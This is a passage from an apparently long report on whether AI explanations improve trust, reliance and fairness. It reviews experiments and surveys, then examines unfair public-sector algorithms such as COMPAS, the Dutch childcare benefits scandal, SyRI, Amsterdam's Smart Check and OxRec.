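| Daish and colleagues | 48 people online | Parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with simulated bias charts | Fairness and accuracy of decisions | Smaller gaps, but about as chance would predict |

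### How far the results carry over to a bank

Most of these participants were members of the public who did a short task for a small payment. In the study with the biographies, they earned 5 pence for each correct answer and finished in about 12 minutes. A loan officer has training, sees thousands of applications, learns which borrowers default and may have to defend a decision to a manager. These differences could make officers better at spotting a bad recommendation, or so used to the model that they stop reading its explanations, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

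These experiments also can show little about how a refused applicant feels, because reading about a fictional home loan is different from losing a home. People whom systems often treat badly may also react differently from the average participant. In the surveys by Kaufman and colleagues, all 19 non-binary people thought the model discriminated, whichever version they saw.

Small samples also make it harder to draw conclusions when a study finds no effect. A study of 267 people that detects no effect of human oversight might have missed a modest one that a larger study would find.

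Such experiments are good at testing general claims. If explanations reliably enabled people to correct unfair models, the randomised experiment with 600 people who were paid to be accurate should have shown some sign of it. Explanations led participants to override the model more often, but their judgement did not improve. The claim could still be true of trained officers with a better model, but that would need to be shown. The studies with deliberately biased models also show that accurate information can increase agreement with a discriminatory model, and that people can see a bias and follow it anyway.

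### Why a statement about bias can do more than a list of features

With Daish and colleagues' result in doubt, the case for direct statements about bias rests mainly on the lending study. That study is not strong evidence, but there is good reason to expect its result. To get from a feature explanation of one refusal to "this model is unfair to women", an officer has to know that certain universities admit mostly women, notice that these universities keep lowering the score, and remember this across many applications. Most people will not do that unprompted. The disclosures gave participants the approval rates and the link between university and gender, so they did not have to work these out themselves.

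People may also revise a hasty judgement when they learn about outcomes. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl cite research in which participants disliked a model's use of sensitive traits, but could change their views once they learned that leaving the traits out might produce worse results for marginalised groups. They could not learn this from a list of the model's features.

Even when the officer is clearly told about a bias, correcting for it is hard. Suppose the model recommends loans for two of five women and three of five men, and the bank tells her that this reflects a bias against women. She now has reason to approve a third woman but doesn't know which one. She may pick someone who will default, or change nothing because no single refusal looks wrong. Several participants in the lending study knew about the bias and still agreed that a particular woman would repay late.

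A bank that can write such a warning has already compared its approval rates and found the cause. It could use that knowledge to retrain the model or drop the university as an input, which would help every applicant however each officer responds to a warning. Goyal and colleagues accept that this would be better, but note that an organisation using someone else's model may be unable to change it.

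## Experiments and surveys on explanations and trust

Experiments can test the claim in official guidance that explanations build trust, but researchers must first choose whether to measure how people feel about a system or what they do with its advice. The two can differ, since a loan officer may praise the bank's model and still overrule it often.

### How psychologists model trust

Much of this research goes back to an article about trust between people at work, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995). They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. How much a person trusts someone depends partly on her own propensity to trust, a general disposition, and partly on how she judges the other party's

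- ability, meaning the skills the task requires;
- benevolence, meaning goodwill towards her;
- integrity, meaning adherence to principles she finds acceptable.

The loan applicant might think the bank is competent and honest but doubt that it cares what happens to her. An explanation of how the model weighed her debts would at most be evidence of the bank's ability. The bank's reasons for using her postcode would be better evidence about its integrity.

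Lee and See (2004) adapted the model to machines in *Trust in Automation*. They replaced the three qualities with performance (how well the system does its job), process (how it works and whether that suits the task) and purpose (why its designers built it). Explanations mostly concern process, while test results concern performance.

Lee and See wanted a person's trust to be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the system can do. They also wanted trust to be specific. An officer whose overall trust in the model is about right may still trust it too much for self-employed applicants and too little for salaried ones.

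### Trust ratings and behaviour

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire in which people rate statements about a system, such as that it is reliable. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports such ratings for a program that searches for the best settings for a task. Participants gave higher overall trust scores when the program explained itself, whether in pictures, rules or ordinary language. They rated it as more reliable and competent, but not as easier to understand and predict, so the explanations seem to have raised trust in some way other than by improving understanding. Scores for propensity to trust also rose. This is odd, because that propensity is a general disposition, and it may mean that the explanations put people in a more favourable mood.

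Behaviour shows whether people follow advice when they should. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured this. In 20 of them, participants made a decision alone, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. Researchers can then distinguish somebody who learned from the advice from somebody who already had the right answer. Two measures use only the cases where the person and the AI disagreed:

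- relative AI reliance is how often people who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's right one;
- relative self-reliance is how often people who started with the right answer kept it when the AI was wrong.

Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not necessarily reveal either. The two-step procedure also has a drawback, because it makes people commit to an answer before they see the score, and a busy loan officer might never form one that early.

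### A worked example of appropriate reliance

Suppose the bank tests its officers on 100 past loans whose outcomes it knows. For each loan, an officer says whether the borrower repaid, after seeing advice that is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20. There are only two possible answers, so rejecting the advice means choosing the opposite. The officer is correct when she accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice:

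correct decisions = 80 × (share of right advice accepted) + 20 × (share of wrong advice rejected)

| What the officer accepts | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of all advice | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| 85% of all advice | 68 | 3 | 71 |
| 85% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice | 68 | 10 | 78 |
| All advice | 80 | 0 | 80 |

An officer who goes from accepting 70 per cent of all advice to accepting 85 per cent gets nine more cases right because she follows a mostly correct model more often. She is no better at telling good advice from bad, and she catches half as many of the model's errors. If she changed because the bank started attaching explanations, the bank would see her accuracy rise and might wrongly conclude that the explanations helped her judge the advice.

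Only the officer who accepts 85 per cent of correct advice and 50 per cent of wrong advice shows appropriate reliance, and hers is far from perfect. She catches 10 errors but also rejects correct advice 12 times, so she would have scored two points higher by accepting all of the model's advice.

The share of advice that people accept reveals little on its own about how accurate their decisions are. When 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong, an officer who accepts 70 makes 50 correct decisions if those 70 include all the wrong ones, and 90 if they include none. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the same calculation for other levels of accuracy.

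### The correlation between explainability and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between the explainability of AI systems and people's trust in them (95 per cent confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). The relationship is weak, with explainability accounting for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust (0.196² ≈ 0.038), although much guidance relies on it.

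Even this figure should be treated with caution. About 78 per cent of the variation between the studies' results reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average combines different relationships. Atf and Lewis searched only computer science publications, which leaves out much of psychology and medicine. They report excluding studies that lacked the necessary statistics, yet they describe 30 of the 90 studies as measuring trust by qualitative methods such as interviews. They also give a second version of the main result, 0.194, with a different interval and a much smaller test statistic.

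The average also does not account for whether the systems deserved trust. In the surveys by Kaufman and colleagues, people who better understood a sexist loan model trusted it less, as they should have. If people who better understood a good model trusted it more, the two results would partly cancel out in the average, even though understanding had made people's trust more appropriate in both cases.

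### How explanations change reliance

By 2020 several experiments had found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that in these experiments the AI alone was more accurate than the people it was helping. In one, people alone detected fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time, the AI alone 87 per cent and the two together 75 per cent. Participants in such a study can improve just by agreeing with the AI more often.

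Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. When participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence level, they did better on every task than people or the AI alone. On the beer reviews they were right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for people alone and 84 per cent for the AI alone.

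Explanations did not significantly improve performance on any task. They tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The exception was the book reviews, where explaining the AI's answer helped people even when the answer was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews unaided, and may have learned to discount its advice.

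In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. Including explanations with the AI's output made no significant difference. The combination beat both people and AI alone when people were better at the task, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, a loan officer who predicts repayment less accurately than the model would have trouble noticing its mistakes.

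*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a newer review by the same researchers, covers generative AI. AI agents searched for and read the studies, and included 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that allowed the comparison, people with AI again did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations.

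This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. An officer can make such gains simply by accepting more advice from a model that performs better than she does. The researchers report no matching gain over whichever did better alone, the person or the model, and they treat the finding as exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

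Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, ran an experiment similar to the worked example. They asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 that was right in 75 per cent of cases. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People rejected 40.0 per cent of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

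Overall accuracy rose by about three percentage points to 65 per cent, narrowly passing the researchers' planned statistical test. Participants would have scored 75 per cent if they had always followed the AI. When they overruled it, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

Some participants also saw two separate verdicts from the AI, one based on the car's photographs and the other on its technical details. When the two verdicts agreed, people who saw them accepted 80.0 per cent of correct advice, compared with 70.8 per cent among people who did not, but caught only 25.0 per cent of errors, compared with 37.5 per cent. The researchers had selected the cars so that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was correct. People apparently took the matching verdicts for independent confirmation, although both came from the same model. Seeing the verdicts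 disagree did not change what people did, though it might have served as a warning.

### Explanations and sources from language models

Explanations that language models give with their answers have a similar effect. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources.

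| What accompanied the answer | Agreement with right answers | Agreement with wrong answers | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Accuracy here is the average over right and wrong answers, and it is low because the researchers picked questions that most people got wrong in a trial run. Explanations increased agreement with both kinds of answer, whereas sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Participants opened the sources only about a quarter of the time, but 45 wrote that they went against the AI's answer when a source contradicted it.

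Participants' own ratings did not show this difference. On a seven-point scale, they rated the justification for an answer 5.52 when an explanation supported a right answer and 5.51 when it supported a wrong one. Explanations also made them more confident and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

Some explanations did help people catch errors. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its figures were 213 million people for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself like this. At the bank, an officer can likewise check a stated debt against the applicant's records, but she has nothing against which to check a claim that debt accounts for 25 per cent of the refusal.

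### Whether people read explanations

An explanation can only help someone who pays attention to it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. They hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of the AI's explanations. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 per cent missed the instruction.

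These people did about as well as people the researchers had watched in a laboratory, so they were not careless in general. The hidden instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. Across the experiment, people spent about half as long on the AI's advice when it agreed with them. That is a sensible way to save time, but it means an explanation will rarely expose an error that the officer and the model share, such as a prejudice about a neighbourhood.

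When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48 per cent of the time if it was right and 34 per cent if it was wrong, so they could to some extent tell good advice from bad. Written explanations made people more likely to switch, but those with no experience of AI switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73 per cent) as when it was right (77 per cent).

### Placebo explanations

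Researchers can test whether the content of an explanation matters by giving some people a placebo, which looks like an explanation but contains no new information. The idea comes from an experiment that the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues published in 1978. People waiting to use a photocopier were nearly as willing to give way to someone who said "because I have to make copies" as to someone who gave a real reason. This held only for small favours, and the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason when the person had many pages to copy.

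Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 Americans to choose the best age to start claiming a state pension in a series of cases. Participants practised on ten cases. After each, one group saw the correct answer with a useful explanation, another saw it with a placebo explanation, and a third saw only the answer. Everyone then did ten more cases without help. The group given useful explanations earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than the other two groups, and the placebo group did no better than the group given only answers. Yet people found the placebos as satisfying as the useful explanations.

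So a bank that surveys customers about its refusal letters could get excellent ratings for letters from which they learn nothing. The experiment also shows that people can learn something useful from explanations. But these explanations were about how pensions work, and participants later used them to make their own decisions, which is closer to recourse than to judging a model's advice.

Shymanski and colleagues describe an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which placebo explanations raised people's trust in a system that recommended healthy food as much as real explanations did. But placebos do not work on everybody. Shymanski and colleagues also cite an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people could tell meaningful highlighting of a picture from meaningless highlighting, and another experiment in which placebos raised trust only when people thought they came from a human.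 The irrelevant statistics that Correll and colleagues added to a racist model had a similar effect to a placebo, although every figure was true.

### Making people think before they accept advice

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the remedies for overreliance into those that explain the system and those that encourage people to weigh the evidence for themselves. The best-known example of the second kind is cognitive forcing, where the software makes people stop and think, for instance by having them decide before they see the advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs in 2021, and Spillner and colleagues report that all three reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but that people liked them less. Raees and Papangelis also list cognitive forcing among the methods that improved reliance, but found no effect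 for explanations based on features or on similar examples.

Making people more suspicious of an AI's advice is not enough to improve their decisions. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate led people to accept wrong advice less often but also to reject right advice more often. In the worked example, that would be like the officer going from accepting 85 per cent of all advice, right or wrong, to accepting 70 per cent. She would then make nine fewer correct decisions.

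*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports a similar result from a test of language models with 400 people. The researchers tried a permanent warning, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the test, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after relying on the AI when they should not have.

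The bank would also have to persuade its officers to tolerate such a system. Recording their own decision before seeing each score will slow them down, and they may start entering decisions to match the score they expect from the model.

### What the public says it wants

These results contrast with what people say in surveys. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Only 46 per cent were willing to trust AI systems, although 66 per cent used AI regularly. People had more confidence in its technical ability than in its safety and its effects on people, which roughly matches the psychologists' distinction between ability and the other grounds for trust. Despite the low overall trust, about two thirds of those who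 used AI at work said that they had relied on its output without evaluating it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute have run two national surveys in Britain called *How do people feel about AI?* In the first, published in 2023, about 4,000 people weighed explanation against accuracy. About one in ten thought making the most accurate decision was more important than explaining it. Nearly a third said that humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them. Most of the others wanted explanations always or sometimes, even if that made the decisions less accurate.

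The second survey, published in 2025, asked roughly 3,500 people what would make them more comfortable with AI. Laws and regulation were chosen by 72 per cent, more than chose either procedures for appealing against AI decisions or information about how AI had made them.

People answer differently when researchers describe the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy in more detail. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. People wanted systems they could understand, especially when the stakes were high or the AI was distributing something scarce. When they had to choose between understanding and accuracy, they prioritized accuracy, including in those situations.

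*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries that met in Coventry and Manchester in 2019. Each jury had 18 members, who spent five days hearing from experts and debating with one another. They chose between a system that was 75 per cent accurate and could provide full explanations, one that was 85 per cent accurate and could provide partial explanations, and one that was 95 per cent accurate and could provide no explanation.

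The jurors favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but valued explanation at least as much for recruitment and criminal justice. They argued that an explanation could help people improve their prospects and help others find and correct bias. Thirty-six people are too few to represent a country, but their reasons are informative. A stroke patient needs the right treatment quickly, whereas a rejected job applicant, much like the refused borrower, may apply again and wants to know what to change.

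### Why demand and effect diverge

The survey and experimental findings differ partly because they concern people in different positions. Most of the reliance experiments put participants in the position of a loan officer who receives a model's advice and decides whether to take it. People who tell pollsters that AI should explain its decisions are probably imagining themselves as the loan applicant. An explanation could help the applicant correct a mistake or apply again even if it doesn't help the officer spot the model's errors.

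The questions also differ in what they ask people to give up. Agreeing that explanations are important takes no effort, but reading one takes time, and choosing an explainable system may mean accepting more mistakes. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) notes that users say they need explanations, while several studies find that people accept algorithmic advice without any. The same person may do both, wanting an explanation to be available but reading it only if something goes wrong.

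People may also value an explanation for what it implies about the organisation. If the bank can explain a refusal, presumably somebody there understands the model and can answer for it. The Britons who wanted humans to make decisions and be able to explain them may have had this in mind, and an appeal to a named reviewer would meet much of the same need. But a placebo explanation can create the same impression, so high customer ratings are poor evidence that anybody at the bank understands its model.

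Public demand for explanations is therefore not evidence that they help officers use a model well. Nor do the experiments with advice rule out that explanations are useful to applicants. A better test of whether they help applicants would be to give people refusals, plant errors in their files, and count how many find the error when given an explanation, a copy of the file, or both.

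## Cases of unfair systems in public use

Journalists, researchers, courts and inspectors have examined several systems that treated people unfairly. For each case, we can use their reports to ask what was unfair, what the people affected wanted to know, what information exposed the unfairness, and whether an explanation of the model would have exposed it too.

### COMPAS

In May 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS, a score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of black defendants had received a medium or high risk rating, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. Among those who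 did reoffend, 48 per cent of white defendants had received a low risk rating, compared with 28 per cent of black defendants.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a rating meant much the same for both groups. In ProPublica's data, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants with a medium or high rating later reoffended. Both sides' figures were correct, but Chouldechova proved that their standards of fairness conflict when groups reoffend at different rates.

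Neither side's argument depended on the formula, which Northpointe kept secret. An explanation would have listed inputs such as age, earlier offences and questionnaire answers, but not race, which the formula did not use. A suspicious reader might have guessed that arrest records carry information about race, but could not have worked out the false positive rates of 45 and 23 per cent from that.

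Eric Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of his COMPAS scores without knowing how the formula produced them. He had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent, and the judge mentioned his high scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check the answers that went into the scores and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But the court required future reports to include a warning that the formula is secret and that some studies suggest it may rate too many minority offenders as high risk. A judge cannot tell from this warning whether a particular defendant's score is too high.

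An explanation would have helped Loomis more than it would have helped ProPublica. The two sides in his case could not agree on how COMPAS took account of his sex, and anyone with the formula could have settled the question. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler describes a similar problem in New York, where the prisoner Glenn Rodríguez found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form. He could not show the parole board how much the error mattered because he did not know how much weight COMPAS gave that answer.

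### The health-risk score

American hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as a nurse who coordinates their care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used score, using the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large hospital. At the score that qualified a patient automatically, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing this disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those who got help from about 18 to 47 per cent.

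The model predicted medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But cost was a poor measure of need. Care for Black patients cost around $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care.

There is no sign that patients asked about the score, and few can have known it existed. The researchers found the problem by comparing scores with actual illnesses. A feature attribution for a patient with a low score might have cited few hospital visits and low past bills, which would be true and look harmless. Telling patients that the score predicted how much they would cost would have been more revealing, because they could then have asked why cost should decide who gets a nurse. Someone would still have needed the medical records to learn how much the use of cost affected Black patients.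 When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a mixture of health and cost instead, the excess of untreated illness among Black patients fell by 84 per cent.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to choose childcare benefit claims for closer checks. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials treated small errors as grounds for reclaiming a whole year's benefit, often many thousands of euros. The state wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

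The parents asked what they had done wrong. Some who requested their files received pages that officials had largely blacked out. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials could not have told parents why the model had picked their claim, because it gave officials a score without reasons. A lawyer for some of the families, the national ombudsman, journalists and members of parliament uncovered the affair over several years, mostly through individual cases and leaked documents. The data protection authority then established that the tax authority had used nationality unlawfully.

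An explanation of the model would have helped a good deal in this case, because people could have objected to an input like "Dutch nationality: yes or no" without any statistics. But it would have exposed only part of the injustice. The rule that a family lost its whole benefit over a small error was a policy separate from the model, and it would have harmed a family that officials had picked at random just as much.

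Amnesty International (2023) warned that Dutch policy still could not prevent another such scandal. It objected, among other things, that the government had neither banned black-box algorithms nor ruled out the use of ethnic origin in risk models. The benefits case more directly supports a ban on using ethnic origin than a ban on black boxes, because a fully readable model could also have used nationality.

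### SyRI

SyRI was a Dutch system that combined data from many public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The state used it only in what it called problem districts. The state refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection, and it had no duty to tell people it had flagged them.

A group of civil society organisations, a trade union and two writers sued over SyRI, and on 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life. The judges accepted that using the system only in poor districts could lead to discrimination. Because they could not inspect the model, they could not tell whether the state had done enough to prevent this. The law also lacked safeguards that might have made up for the secrecy.

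The court found that the state had made it impossible to determine whether SyRI discriminated, and it held this against the state rather than the claimants. In Loomis's case, secrecy had counted against Loomis. The SyRI ruling is probably the strongest judicial support for the argument that fairness requires transparency, but the judges wanted something they could check, and an explanation to each flagged resident would not have provided that. They would also have needed to know whom SyRI flagged in practice. Anyone could see the choice of districts, the scheme's most suspicious feature, without examining the model.

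### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Rotterdam had its own model for detecting welfare fraud. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent two years obtaining the training data, model file and code, as described in *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*. According to the newsroom's *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the model ranked people partly by their clothing and their fluency in Dutch, and targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds. Few of the people under investigation knew that a model had scored them. A truthful explanation alone might have caused outrage, because people can object to being scored on their clothes without knowing anyone else's result.

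In 2019 Amsterdam began to design Smart Check, a model for selecting which new welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and in more than half of their investigations they find nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and to select them more accurately.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that mostly adds up a separate score for each input, so a person can see what each one contributed. The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations.

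The city also gave the code and several versions of the model to Lighthouse Reports, which investigated with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The reporters could not lawfully see individual applicants' data, so the city ran their tests and sent back totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* acknowledges that this required some trust and that the city could not exactly reproduce all of its earlier results.

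For the first version of the model, the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were as follows.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the first three measures the model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants, and on the last it disadvantaged Dutch ones. The city made a political choice about what fairness meant. It decided to equalise the second measure, the share of each group that it would investigate without good reason, because it wanted to spread that burden evenly.

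The first version did badly by this standard. It was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city then checked its caseworkers in the same way, which organisations rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the city changed how much weight each past case had in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose files had deserved investigation and more weight to those whose files had not. It did the reverse for Western applicants. In tests, the retrained model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of the two groups. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, but the city had not examined the results for parents.

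In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. This was roughly the reverse of the first version's bias. The model also flagged more people for investigation than before and was no better than caseworkers at choosing them. In November the alderman responsible for social affairs ended the pilot. The project cost the city about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

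Lighthouse Reports could partly explain why the system flagged too many people. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in ordinary practice, so the threshold was probably too low. Lighthouse Reports could not explain why the bias had changed direction, though some of the change may be due to chance because the pilot was small.

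An explanation of the model could not have given any warning of this. The model was interpretable all along and was the same in the last tests as in the pilot, so an applicant's list of 15 contributions would have looked equally harmless both times. Only a count of wrong flags by group showed the difference. The model's public description is still reassuring. *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the government's Algorithm Register, states that the model treats groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, in a version last changed almost two years after the city gave up.

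Information about the model did help earlier, when the city presented its plans to the Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included welfare recipients and their advocates. The council's objections led the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age. But one member, Anke van der Vliet, said the council mainly wanted to know "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" The council also argued that screening everybody was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Answering that objection required a justification of the policy, and the council withdrew when it didn't get one it found satisfactory.

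Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had another objection to the bias tests. A model that treats migrants and women fairly on average may still be unfair to migrant women, and there are always more combinations to check. He would rather the city had built a model to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply.

Without the model, Amsterdam returned to caseworkers whom its own figures had shown to be biased. Complaints are unlikely to reveal this bias, because a woman whom a caseworker sends for investigation cannot see how many men with similar files he let through. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, counts only four complaints about the city's welfare services since 2020 that officials had registered with the word "discrimination".

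### A Dutch reoffending score in 2026

On 12 February 2026 the Dutch probation services suspended OxRec, a tool that estimates whether a suspect or offender will commit another crime. Staff had used it about 43,500 times a year and included its estimates in their advice to the courts. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), found that the software had never calculated the risk correctly since its introduction in 2018.

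The worst mistake was a simple swap of the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, which made the software overestimate the risk for people who were not in prison and underestimate it for those who were. The weight for drug problems was also wrong (0.512 instead of 0.571). Another problem was a deliberate choice to give everyone 30.75 per cent of the points for having a migration background, because the probation services didn't want the tool to ask about it. That figure was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners whose records the developers had used.

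The inspectorate estimated that about 21 per cent of the risk categories for general reoffending were wrong, two thirds of them too low. It got this figure by simulating every possible combination of inputs, so the share among real people may have been different.

OxRec was about as transparent as such tools get. Its developers had published the formula with all its weights, and each factor simply raises or lowers the risk. But the software used a different formula, so an explanation that a probation officer wrote from the published one would have been clear but wrong. The inspectors found the errors by reading the code. In principle, a defence lawyer could also have found them by calculating a client's score by hand and comparing it with the percentage in the probation report. Testing the software with changed inputs would also have raised suspicion, because it would have rated the same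 person as less risky in prison than outside it. The case supports the CJEU's insistence on explaining the procedure a company "actually applied".

The published formula exposed another problem. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck pointed out that one input, a score for the person's neighbourhood, might stand in for ethnicity. A member of parliament raised this in Van Nispen and Dekker's *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP) aan de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2020), and the minister answered that the score selected people by socio-economic status, not by origin. The probation services added that the score changed the estimated risk by only 0 to 2 per cent on average. Such a small effect is also a reason to leave the score out. The services did not test the tool for discrimination. In 2026 the government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that using the neighbourhood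 score and income might discriminate indirectly.

Transparency allowed an outsider to ask the right question six years before the suspension, but nothing happened because nobody with the power to act collected the figures. Probation officers could not easily notice problems, because the software did not show them the weights and a training podcast told them that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. Their final assessments agreed with OxRec 78 per cent of the time.

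The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the justice ministry's reply to the inspectorate, accepts that nobody can establish afterwards whether officers would have given different advice had OxRec worked correctly, let alone whether judges would have decided differently. The people who were harmed therefore can't be identified. The probation services had by then corrected the swapped formulas, and they intend to bring OxRec back.

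### How exposure happens

| Case | What was unfair | What those affected asked | What exposed it | Would explaining the model have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | More false alarms for black defendants | Loomis: how did the formula reach my score? | Scores compared with later charges | No, though it would have answered Loomis |
| Health-risk score | Sicker Black patients missed out on help | Nothing on record | Scores compared with illnesses | Partly, by revealing that the score predicted cost |
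| Childcare benefits | Selection by nationality; ruinous repayments | What did I do wrong? | Case files, leaks, official inquiries | Yes for nationality, no for the repayments |
| SyRI | Secret profiling of poor districts; discrimination unproven | What does the model use, and is it lawful? | A lawsuit | Partly; the judges would also have needed to know whom it flagged |
| Rotterdam | Scores for clothing and language | Little, as few knew of the model | Training data, model file and code | Largely yes |
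| Amsterdam | Wrong flags fell unequally, in changing directions | Is this to my advantage, and why do it at all? | Error counts by group | No |
| OxRec | Wrong risk scores; possible proxies for ethnicity | Van Dijck, an outsider: does it profile by ethnicity? | Inspection of the code; the published formula | Yes for the proxies; for the errors, only if it described the actual software |

The judgements in the last column were made in hindsight. Nationality looks like an obvious problem in a list of inputs now that the scandal is public, but the officials who included it presumably saw nothing wrong with it.

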